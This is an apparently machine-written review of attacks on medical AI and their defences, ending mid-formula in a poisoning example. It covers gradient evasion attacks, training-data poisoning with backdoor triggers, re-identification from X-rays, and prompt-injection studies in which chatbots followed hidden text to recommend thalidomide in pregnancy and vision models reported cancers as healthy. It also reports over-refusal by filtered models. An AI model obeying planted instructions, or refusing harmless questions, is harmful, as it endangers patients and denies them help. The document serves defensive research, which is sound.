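# Defending medical AI against attack while protecting patient data

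## Medical AI systems, their attackers and the patient data at stake

Medical AI systems are programs that learn patterns from past patients' records and apply them to new patients. The best known look for signs of disease in images, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, diabetic damage in a photograph of the retina, or melanoma in a picture of a mole. Others estimate which intensive-care patients are likely to die, screen insurance claims or draft clinical notes. A few work without a clinician's input, and in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the first image-reading program that diagnoses this way onto the market. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cited that decision when they asked what fraud and harm could follow if someone deliberately fooled such a program.

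An attacker can try to make a medical AI system give wrong answers or try to extract confidential patient records from it. A trained model keeps traces of the data it learned from, and skilful questioning can sometimes recover them.

### One X-ray model, from the scanner to the ward

A model that detects pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, learns from records of routine care. A technician takes the image, the hospital's picture archive stores it, and a radiologist writes a report. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes one such collection, with 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled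 non-medical images*, a program used the radiologists' reports to label each of 14 findings in that collection as positive, negative or uncertain. So anyone who can alter an image, or a sentence in a report, can alter what the model learns. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists the people with such access as radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They all need it for their ordinary jobs, and they could alter the training data without touching the model's code.

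Outside parties can influence a medical AI model during training. Developers seldom train a model from scratch. Finlayson and colleagues built their pneumothorax model from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and adjusted it on public X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding". Whoever supplies the starting network therefore shapes the model before any hospital sees it. Several hospitals may also train a model together, either by pooling their records or by federated learning, in which they exchange model updates instead of records. In federated learning, a partner hospital can change the shared model through the updates it sends.

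After a model is released, outside users can submit images and read the scores. If the developers publish the model file, outsiders can take it apart and study it for as long as they like. Even without the file, an attacker may be able to build a close copy because, as Finlayson and colleagues observed, nearly all the successful medical image models of the time adapted one of a few standard networks. Images for training the copy are easy to find. *Navigating the unseen peril* describes the chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as open for anyone to download. The vendor also keeps access through updates, although hospitals install these slowly. In 2013, most US hospitals still coded diagnoses with a 1978 edition of the disease classification, even though its replacement had come out in 1990.

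In daily use, the image goes from the X-ray machine through the archive to the model, which returns a probability, and a radiologist reads both the image and the probability. Any staff member, contractor or network intruder who handles the file on the way can change it. If a language model then drafts the report from the scan and the patient's notes, the possible attackers also include everyone whose words end up in those notes, including the referring clinic and the patient.

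### What each attack does

An evasion attack changes the input of a finished model, here the scan, so that the answer comes out wrong. The model itself stays as it was. Researchers usually restrict the attacker to changes that a radiologist would not notice, and they call the limit the perturbation budget, η. In a common version, with x as the original image and x′ as the altered one, no pixel may move by more than η:

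|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ η for every pixel i

Within that limit, the attacker searches for the x′ that pushes the model furthest from the right answer. The change looks like faint noise but would almost never arise by chance, so a model can score very well on ordinary scans and still be vulnerable to this attack. Other evasion attacks are visible, such as a printed patch in the picture or a slight rotation.

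Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Sometimes this creates a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally except when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark in one corner of an X-ray. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor unless the test images happen to contain the trigger.

In a prompt injection attack, a language model follows instructions contained in text or an image that it was given as data. A line in a referral letter could change the model's summary for the next doctor, or make the model disclose details from other documents it can access.

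Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a patient's record was in its training data. A model that has fitted its training records too closely tends to answer more confidently about them than about new ones, and an attacker can use that difference. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, adds that small hospital data sets make such memorising more likely. Membership alone can be sensitive. If every training record came from an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the set also learns that the neighbour attended the clinic.

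Reconstruction goes further and recovers some or all of the content of training records. Encrypting the data during training does not rule this out. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a model's answers can leak information even if training kept every record secret.

| Attack | What it damages | Access it needs | Who has that access to the X-ray model |
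|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Correct answers | The input of the finished model | Staff who handle scans, a clinic that forwards them |
| Data poisoning | Correct answers | Some of the training records or labels | Hospital staff, a partner hospital, a data supplier |
| Backdoor | Correct answers, when the trigger appears | Training data or the model itself, and later the input | An insider, or a vendor together with someone who supplies scans |
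| Prompt injection | Correct answers or confidentiality | Any text or image that the language model reads | Patients, referring clinics, authors of stored documents |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Questions to the model, and usually the record in question | An outside user |
| Reconstruction | Confidentiality | Questions to the model, the model file or its training updates | An outside user, a partner hospital, whoever runs the shared training |

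An attacker's knowledge of the system matters as well as their access to it. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and design, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests show how a system holds up in the worst case, though they may look unrealistic. They also cover adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows which defence is in place. Keeping a model's details secret gives little protection when its design is standard. Finlayson and colleagues altered X-rays to fool a second network with the same design, which they had trained separately, and most of those images also fooled the original model.

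### Why removing names does not make a record anonymous

Hospitals usually protect patients in shared data by removing identifiers. For MIMIC-CXR, this meant cleaning the information stored with each image, removing text burned into the picture, and replacing identifying words in the reports with underscores. Reviewers then read 2,238 reports by hand and found eight identifying items that the software had missed. That is a low rate, but if the sample was typical, the whole collection would contain about 800 such items. In a larger lapse, Google and the NIH called off the release of 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017, two days before publication, because the images still contained personal information.

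Better software could prevent such mistakes, but an X-ray can itself identify the patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification...* (Packhäuser, Gündel et al., 2022) describes a network trained to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. On 100,000 pairs from patients the network had not seen, it reached an AUC of 0.994. (AUC measures how well a model tells two groups apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) The network relied mostly on the shape of the ribs and lungs, and a version of it still recognised 86% of matching pairs taken twelve years apart.

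This makes a linkage attack possible. Someone who has one X-ray with a name on it, perhaps from another hospital, can use the network to search the "anonymous" collection for likely matches and link the data recorded with those images to the named patient. In the NIH set, according to *Channel and Spatial Attention in Chest X-Ray Radiographs*, that data includes age, sex, a patient number, the number of follow-up scans and any of 14 disease findings.

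The headline score somewhat overstates how well the attack would work, because half of the test pairs were true matches. In a search for one patient through the whole collection, nearly every comparison is a non-match, and the network's measured error rate would produce about 2,000 false hits. Ranking the images by similarity avoids much of this problem, and the top-ranked image belonged to the right patient in 99.6% of searches. In practice, the attack is limited by the need for a named X-ray to start from.

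Replacing each name with a code number (pseudonymisation) does not prevent this, because the attacker matches the images themselves. Another technique, k-anonymity, alters the data until each record could belong to at least k people, which limits the chance of a correct guess to 1/k. Packhäuser and colleagues warn that it fails against an attacker with background knowledge. Some owners restrict access instead. Users of MIMIC-CXR need credentials, and *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* reports that the user agreement forbids passing on any image, even one already in the public domain. This protection depends on users keeping to the agreement.

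Being able to recognise a patient from an X-ray can also help a defender. An insurer that keeps a patient's earlier X-rays could check whether a new one shows the same person, which would catch a clinic that submits an X-ray of somebody else's collapsed lung. Finlayson and colleagues noted that this check does not stop an evasion attack, because the altered image still shows the right patient.

### Who would gain

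Finlayson and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper that the way Americans pay for health care invites attacks on medical AI. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a short policy article in *Science* by researchers in medicine, law and computing, developed the argument, starting with the payment system. Insurers in the United States approve or refuse billions of claims a year, largely based on codes that describe what the patient had and what the doctor did. Doctors and hospitals want to maximise these payments and insurers want to minimise them, and both sides already shape the information the other sees. Some providers practise upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others choose selectively among accurate codes. For example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors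 not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse it, and to bill component illnesses such as high blood pressure instead. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the input to get a particular output.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected the same contest to continue once insurers used machine learning to decide approvals. In their example, an insurer refuses to pay for removing a mole unless a melanoma model confirms the need, and dishonest clinics respond by submitting pictures of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking identities, the clinics switch to evasion attacks on the right patient's picture. An attacker would do best to choose borderline cases, where specialists disagree and no reviewer could show that the answer was wrong. The same reasoning applies to the pneumothorax model,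 since a positive chest X-ray often justifies better-paid procedures such as a CT scan or a biopsy.

Other parties have motives too. A company running a drug trial could alter the post-treatment scans if the regulator let a model measure the result. An insurer could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified for surgery it would have to cover. A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid could word the record to get past a risk score, and consider this good care. For language models that give medical advice, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names pharmaceutical companies and healthcare providers among those who might profit. Abtahi and colleagues also list sabotage of a rival and hostility towards a particular group of patients as motives. Attackers who target confidentiality gain the information itself, such as a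 diagnosis, a treatment history or the name of a clinic.

The fraud argument rests on incentives, and in March 2019 its proponents said that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. It also depends on insurers requiring a model's confirmation before they pay. Until they do, a fraudster can simply enter a more expensive billing code. The case for poisoning by insiders is similarly indirect. Abtahi and colleagues worked out eight hypothetical attack scenarios and rated their own confidence as medium in five and low in three. Laboratory work has shown that such attacks can succeed, but a motive and a working method don't show that an attack has happened.

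The *Science* article was cautious about remedies because rules written too early might guard against the wrong threat and hold up useful software. Its most concrete suggestion was for the scanner to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the image file, at the moment of capture. If the file that reaches the model gives a different fingerprint, somebody has changed it since capture. The check would not detect a patch placed in front of the lens, because the patch is already in the image when the scanner captures it.

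### Looking for an attack in closed records

Comparing two hashes reveals nothing about the patient, but most other ways of finding an attack require a close look at patient data. Eniolade's own work is a small example. Hospitals that deploy models often lack the statistical skill, software or time to audit them, so Eniolade tested whether AI agents could do it from a written specification. Two of the three agents succeeded in every run. However, the scoring method has not been peer reviewed, and following a specification is easier than deciding what to look for. Each agent needed both the model and a set of patient records. Eniolade could publish the breast-cancer data, but anyone who wants to repeat the intensive-care half of the test must apply separately for access to the records.

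Poisoning is even harder to detect. In a scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, 250 corrupted images in a training set of a million (0.025%) cause a model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. These errors resemble existing inequalities in medical care. To tell sabotage from bias, an investigator would have to link each patient's images, reports and outcomes, probably across several hospitals. The main privacy laws, HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, allow such analysis under certain conditions, and Abtahi and colleagues regard the difficulties as operational rather than absolute. Most institutions nevertheless avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Federated learning makes detection harder still, because each hospital can examine only its own patients' data.

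In another scenario, attackers recruit several hundred people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, so that false histories enter the records used to train the next model. Privacy law would protect those records like any others. A hospital would need evidence of a plot to justify searching across patients' records, but only that search could provide it.

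## Laboratory tests of manipulated scans, signals and text

Researchers can attack a published model, using public images, and count the wrong answers to see how easily an attacker could mislead a finished model. This avoids the need for closed records. Most of the evidence on evasion attacks and prompt injection comes from tests like these. Their weakness is that the results depend heavily on what the tester decides the attacker knows and may change.

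### The one-step gradient attack

Many image experiments start from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015. It alters an input in a single step:

x′ = x + η · sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and x′ is the altered one. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one, and training reduces it. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign, which is +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. Multiplying the signs by the perturbation budget, η, gives the change to each pixel, which is the largest allowed in the direction that raises the loss.

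The attack changes each pixel only slightly, but every change moves the model's output in the same direction. For example, a simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If the image has 224 × 224 pixels, the weights are all 0.01 in size, and η is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack shifts the total by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 5. If the total is a log-odds score, as it usually is, that shift lowers a 95% probability of pneumothorax to about 11%. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by about 0.02, because most of its effects cancel out.

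A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps every pixel within η of its starting value. An attacker without the model file can take the gradient from a close copy. In the 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, PGD cut the pneumothorax model's accuracy from about 95% to zero.

The one-step attack also works on tables of measurements. Eniolade applied it to models that classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of cell samples, and to models that predict death in intensive care from eight values such as heart rate and oxygen level. On the tumour data, with η at 0.15, the AUC of a plain logistic regression fell from above 0.99 to nearly zero, meaning it ranked almost every benign sample as more dangerous than the malignant ones. On the intensive-care data, with η at 0.05, AUC fell by 0.23 for the same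 type of model and by 0.68 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

These η values are hard to compare because they apply to different scales. Eniolade's intensive-care data were standardised, so 0.05 is a twentieth of the usual spread between patients, or roughly one beat a minute for heart rate. The tumour measurements kept their original units. A change of 0.15 is trivial for the area of a cell nucleus, which is in the hundreds, but larger than the typical smoothness score of about 0.1. Part of the tumour result may therefore come from samples that no laboratory could produce.

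The kind of noise used to attack images would make a smooth electrocardiogram jagged, which a cardiologist would notice. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) therefore restricted the attacker to smooth changes. A network that detected rhythm disorders from single-lead recordings still changed its diagnosis on 74% of the traces it had classified correctly.

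### Large pretrained models

Recent tests have moved on to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) covers eight kinds of medical image, from CT and X-ray to microscope slides. Models fine-tuned in the standard way did well on unaltered images, but under PGD their accuracy fell to roughly 25–26%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. HuatuoGPT-Vision, an existing medical model, still answered about half the questions correctly under attack, with 35% on CT and 62% on microscopy. Fine-tuning for medicine therefore did not make models resistant to attack, and high scores on the ordinary benchmark did not reveal the weakness.

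Commercial models are harder to attack this way because their owners keep the files private. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes images designed to mislead models, including GPT-5, without access to their files. It scores attacks on a scale that combines their success with how little they change the image. Its method scored 0.418 on GPT-5, compared with 0.336 for an earlier attack, and up to 0.738 on the open model InternVL. These scores can be used to compare attacks, but they can't be converted into a share of patients with a wrong diagnosis. The GPT-5 result therefore shows that the attack carries over to a closed model, but gives little indication of how often it would cause harm.

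*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) criticises the pixel budget, arguing that numerically small changes need not look like anything a real X-ray would show, and that realistic variation can fool a model too. It uses a text-guided diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce plausible-looking changes, and compares them with the standard pixel attacks on several networks. A test that only counts changes smaller than η would miss such images, and a defence tuned to the same limit might miss them too.

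### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it is still learning. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average, across training images, of [ the maximum loss over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ η ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The inner part searches for the most damaging version of each image within the budget, and the outer part adjusts θ so that the model performs as well as possible on those versions. In practice, PGD runs the inner search at every training step, so training takes several times more computation.

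The model also loses some accuracy on ordinary images. Madry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs, with η at 8 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network still got fewer than half right under a strong PGD attack. Part of the loss occurs because faint patterns in an image can be useful, and a model that must ignore every change smaller than η has to ignore those patterns too. In an X-ray, a faint pattern may be a sign of disease. A hospital would be accepting more everyday errors in return for protection against an attack that may never happen, and that trade-off looks better for a model that approves payments than for one that screens for early cancer.

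Reported gains on medical images are large. In *SafeMed-R1*, adversarially fine-tuned models kept high accuracy under the PGD attack that had reduced standard models to guessing. Models that reasoned step by step before answering also did better under attack than those that answered directly, but they did worse on clean images. Eniolade's tree-based models, trained on one-step attacks, lost none of their AUC when he attacked them again with the same method.

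### Why strong-looking defences failed

Eniolade offers two explanations for that perfect score. The models may have learned to resist the attack, or the attack may have been badly aimed. Decision trees have no gradient, so Eniolade used one from a simple stand-in model. If the stand-in was a poor match, the attack amounted to harmless noise. His test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

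This ambiguity has made many defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient, for instance by adding randomness or by passing the image through a step that has no useful gradient. Standard attacks then failed, although images that could fool the model still existed. The researchers wrote new attacks for each design, which replaced the blocked step with a smooth approximation or averaged over the randomness. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

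The defences had looked strong because their inventors tested them with attacks made for undefended models. An adaptive attacker first works out what the defence relies on. Training on a weak attack can also make a model look stronger than it is. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, networks trained only on one-step attacks with the CIFAR-10 budget were about 95% accurate against that attack and 0% accurate against PGD. A medical study that reports success against the same attack it trained on is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Testing against several adaptive attacks gives stronger evidence. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within η can alter the answer, does not depend on which attacks are tried, but it covers only limited cases.

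### Altered CT scans and the radiologists who read them

Altered scans can also mislead people. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, trained an image generator to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, blending the change into the surrounding tissue. The attack sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, because it aims to alter what the scan shows about the patient. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and called 94% of the patients with a removed tumour healthy. After the researchers explained the attack and gave them a mixed set to read, the radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours and missed 87% of the removals. The altered scans fooled a lung-screening program just as easily.

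Three readers make a small sample, but the gap between the two error rates after the warning is plausible, because a reader can inspect a suspected fake tumour, whereas a removed tumour leaves only normal-looking lung. The team also showed that the attack could work in a hospital by intercepting and altering CT scans on its internal network during an authorised penetration test. The hash check from the *Science* article addresses this kind of tampering between the scanner and the reader.

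### Simulated consultations

Attackers can manipulate language models with ordinary sentences, without using gradients. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated consultations between a patient and a chatbot. Each of their 12 scenarios targeted a harmful recommendation, such as red ginseng for someone with active bleeding, an opioid for a cough, or thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Each consultation had six turns. A program inserted hidden text into the patient's message at the third turn, and the researchers checked whether the chatbot made the harmful recommendation at the fourth. In the milder scenarios, the hidden text tailored the bad advice to the patient's situation. In the most dangerous ones, it contained invented meta-analyses and guideline extracts attributed to reputable sources.

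The team ran each scenario three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without the attack. Of the 216 conversations, 108 contained an attack, and 102 of those attacks succeeded, which gives the headline rate of 94.4%. Without an attack, the chatbots made the target recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations. Every attack on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini succeeded. Claude 3 Haiku resisted in 6 of its 36 attacked conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

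At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the bad advice. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reported that the advice persisted more than 80% of the time for all three models, but the journal paper gives 39% for Claude 3 Haiku. The paper's scenario list places five scenarios in the most dangerous category, which would make 45 attacks, but its results include 36. This discrepancy does not affect the overall total.

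In October 2025 the team repeated the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of the time. Code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message before it left the computer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. With so few runs, five successes out of five are consistent with any true rate above about one half, but the results still show that the newer safeguards had not solved the problem.

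The follow-up's implications for patients are less clear. Code that can rewrite a patient's messages in the browser could probably also rewrite the chatbot's replies on the screen, however well the model resisted. The attack is more relevant to models that take in text from old notes, retrieved guidelines, third-party plug-ins or other sources outside the conversation, where the attacker controls only one source. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Korean protocol on the commercial flagship models of 2026 yet. The newest model in the medical prompt-injection studies is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that researchers tested in October 2026 with text planted in patient records.

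### Instructions inside images and video

Attackers can also hide text inside a picture. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT slices, melanoma photographs and tissue slides. They added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. It appeared in the accompanying text, in the picture itself, or in a picture shown just before it, sometimes in tiny or low-contrast lettering that was nearly invisible. Across 594 attacks on four models, the share of cancers missed rose sharply.

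| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models missed far too many cancers for clinical use. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker might also create false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap, using 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of four models, scored 0.80 without an attack, 0.45 with misleading text alongside the video, and 0.50 with a misleading label on screen throughout the clip. A label that appeared only briefly lowered its score by less than 0.10. GPT-o4-mini-high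 fell from 0.65 to 0.21 with the text attack.

In the bleeding test, a label falsely announcing a bleed cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict, the label caused errors in these descriptions as well as in the verdicts. This step-by-step format raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Reasoning helped under the pixel attacks in *SafeMed-R1*, but in this test its effect depended on the model.

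### Filters, warnings and separating instructions from data

The simplest defence is to add a sentence of instruction to the prompt. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which chatbots elaborated on invented medical terms in fictional cases. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the error rate, but the test involved only false details, with no determined attacker. Clusmann and colleagues tested whether a prompt demanding ethical behaviour would protect models from hidden instructions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly, with successful attacks falling from 65% to 28%. They also had a second copy of each model inspect the image for malicious content and correct the first answer. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

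*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared seven published defences under the same conditions, using 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers added a passage to each patient record arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model an instruction and six tried to persuade it, for example by citing an expert consensus. The defences included MDAgents, in which several copies of a language model play clinicians and confer on harder cases. Conferring did not reliably help, since every simulated clinician had read the same added passage. With Llama-3.3-70B, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

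The table gives results for MDAgents. An attack counts as successful if the system answers correctly without the passage but picks the attacker's choice when the passage is included.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.8-27B | Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy without attack, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 90.5% / 78.8% |
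| Markers around the patient record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 90.5% / 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter that blocks suspect records | 18.7% | 36.3% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that deletes suspect text | 15.0% | 23.9% | 90.7% / 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to obey only trusted instructions | not tested | 54.7% | not tested / 61.9% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 89.0% / 81.2% |

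Defences that separate instructions from data did badly against these attacks. Putting markers around the record made no useful difference, and Meta-SecAlign barely reduced the attacks while lowering ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points. These defences did badly because a false expert opinion contains no instructions and has the same form as the opinions in genuine records. With the best existing defence against it, the expert-consensus note still changed the answer in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The blocking filter also has a drawback that the attack rate doesn't measure. The system gives no answer for a record that the filter flags, so an attacker could use the filter to switch the system off for a chosen patient.

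The last row is the method that Sakib and colleagues propose. They noticed that a model which had followed a planted note would, in 84–89% of cases, reject the same note when asked to judge it against the patient's findings. Their defence first sorts the sentences of the record into findings (symptoms, examinations, test results) and judgements (diagnoses, recommendations, instructions). If some judgement supports the system's decision, a checker tests every judgement against the findings alone. The system then deletes those that fail and decides again. The supervisor model of Clusmann and colleagues may have done so much worse because it was looking at the same doctored picture, whereas this checker never treats the suspect note as evidence.

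Sakib and colleagues report that the method also held up against attackers who knew about it and attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the answer. But this is an October 2026 preprint, and the image defences of 2018 also looked good until outsiders attacked them. The sorting step is the obvious target. If an attacker planted a false laboratory result instead of a false opinion, it would be sorted as trusted, and the check would then favour the wrong answer.

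Performance also drops in free-text tasks. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces 9,697 test items, 1,226 of which contain an attack, either in the user's question or in a retrieved document. A language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. On the document attacks, the method of Sakib and colleagues reduced the share of harmful answers given by MDAgents with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%, a much smaller improvement than on the exam questions.

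*MPIB* also tested defences of its own on 13 open models. The best result against attacks in the question was severe harm in 50.7% of answers, from Qwen-2.5-72B with a filter that rewrites the question, compared with 65.7% without the filter. Telling models to rank their own instructions above other text reduced severe harm in some but increased it in others, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose from 76.1% to 86.6%. Specialist medical training did not protect models, and Meditron-7B's rate was 98.5% with no defence. The defences also made some models refuse more harmless questions. With both filters on, Meditron-70B wrongly refused 33.6% of them, up from 16.0%.

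These percentages are somewhat uncertain. The published counts imply 67 question attacks and 64 document attacks for each combination of model and defence, so the improvement for Qwen-2.5-72B amounts to ten answers. More importantly, the grading model returned a usable grade only 72.8% of the time, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted every unusable grade as severe harm, as a precaution for patient safety. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, but comparisons between models are more reliable, at least for attacks in the question.

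### Limits on access, fixed rules and clinician review

Defences outside the model do not depend on its judgement, and the most basic is to limit its access to data and tools. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) gives the example of a single typed request that could lead a poorly secured assistant with access to confidential records to list every patient with HIV. If the assistant can open only the record of the patient in the room, it cannot produce that list. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a general survey, recommends this principle of least privilege for every tool an AI agent can use, together with isolated execution and human approval before risky actions. It notes that a prompt injection that would only mislead a chatbot can make an agent with tools leak data or act on its own.

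These recommendations are based on sound engineering experience with other software, but the medical experiments above did not test them. They also protect confidentiality far better than accuracy. An assistant with access to only one record can still give that patient thalidomide advice if the record contains a planted note.

Fixed rules could catch some of these harmful recommendations. A program that checks each recommendation against a list of banned combinations would stop thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy, and meperidine for a patient on a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, however persuasive the invented evidence. Those three make up a quarter of the scenarios in the Korean study. Dose limits would do little to stop an opioid at a normal dose for a headache, and no standard list would flag red ginseng for high blood pressure. Lee and colleagues suspected that Claude 3 Haiku refused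 to recommend thalidomide because of a keyword filter, and warned that rewording could get past such a filter. A rule that checks the drug code and dose in the structured prescription would be harder to evade than one that searches the chatbot's prose. None of the injection studies measured how well either kind of rule works. But TORTUS, which makes clinical note-taking software, has tried a guardrail in a British regulatory sandbox, and outside red-teamers have attacked the prescription-renewal service Doctronic.

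Clusmann and colleagues want humans to double-check critical decisions, and in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* the hospital's chief AI officer says that human oversight must remain central. But the Korean experiments did not include clinicians, and the best direct evidence on expert review is still the CT study, in which radiologists missed most of the removed tumours even after being warned. Review probably works when the reviewer has a source that the attacker has not touched. For example, a surgeon who sees blood will not believe a screen that reports none. But the surgeon cannot see a sponge left inside a closed abdomen, and an error in a summary of a 200-page record will go unnoticed if nobody reads the record.

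### AI agents as security auditors

Hospitals would need to run such tests on their own models. Eniolade's June 2026 trial tested how much of this work AI agents could do as auditors. Each agent had to write its own code for four tests described in a written specification, using at most 40 commands. The tests were the one-step gradient attack, membership inference, a check on whether predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and a measure of how far a patient's values must move before the prediction flips. The agent then had to combine the results into a security score from 0 to 100.

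Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all their runs, while GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. In its failed runs, GPT-4o stopped before writing the report, made an arithmetic mistake in the weighted total, or submitted an empty file. All 54 runs together cost about $47, which is very little for an institution that currently does no adversarial testing.

An agent earned a perfect mark when its figures matched Eniolade's reference answers within set tolerances, so the agents inherited the weaknesses of the specification. Every successful run on the hardened tumour model reproduced a flawless score for the gradient attack, although it is unclear whether the attack was ever aimed properly. The model scored 90 overall, which Eniolade's scheme labels fit for production. An experienced auditor would have treated the flawless result as a reason to try a second attack, but the experiment did not test whether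 an agent would.

The set-up also poses a privacy risk. Eniolade ran the commands in a sealed container, but the agents ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so anything a command printed went to those companies. This hardly matters for a public tumour data set, but a hospital that used the same agent on its own records would have to ensure that commands returned only totals and scores, or run the agent on a model hosted on its own servers.

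## Experiments with corrupted training data

To study poisoning, researchers have to train the model themselves, often many times with different amounts of corrupted data. This takes far more computing than attacking a finished model, so most of the evidence comes from small models, public data sets and faults that are easy to measure.

### How a few records leave a lasting fault

Training changes a model's adjustable numbers a little at a time, and each record pushes them in the direction that lowers the loss on that record. A simple model with one weight per pixel shows why a few records can matter. Suppose the bottom-left corner of every ordinary X-ray is black, with brightness 0. An insider puts a white mark there, with brightness 1, on some X-rays that show a pneumothorax, and labels them "no finding". After each batch of B images, training changes the weight w of that corner pixel as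 follows:

change in w = −(r / B) × the sum over the batch of (p − y) · x

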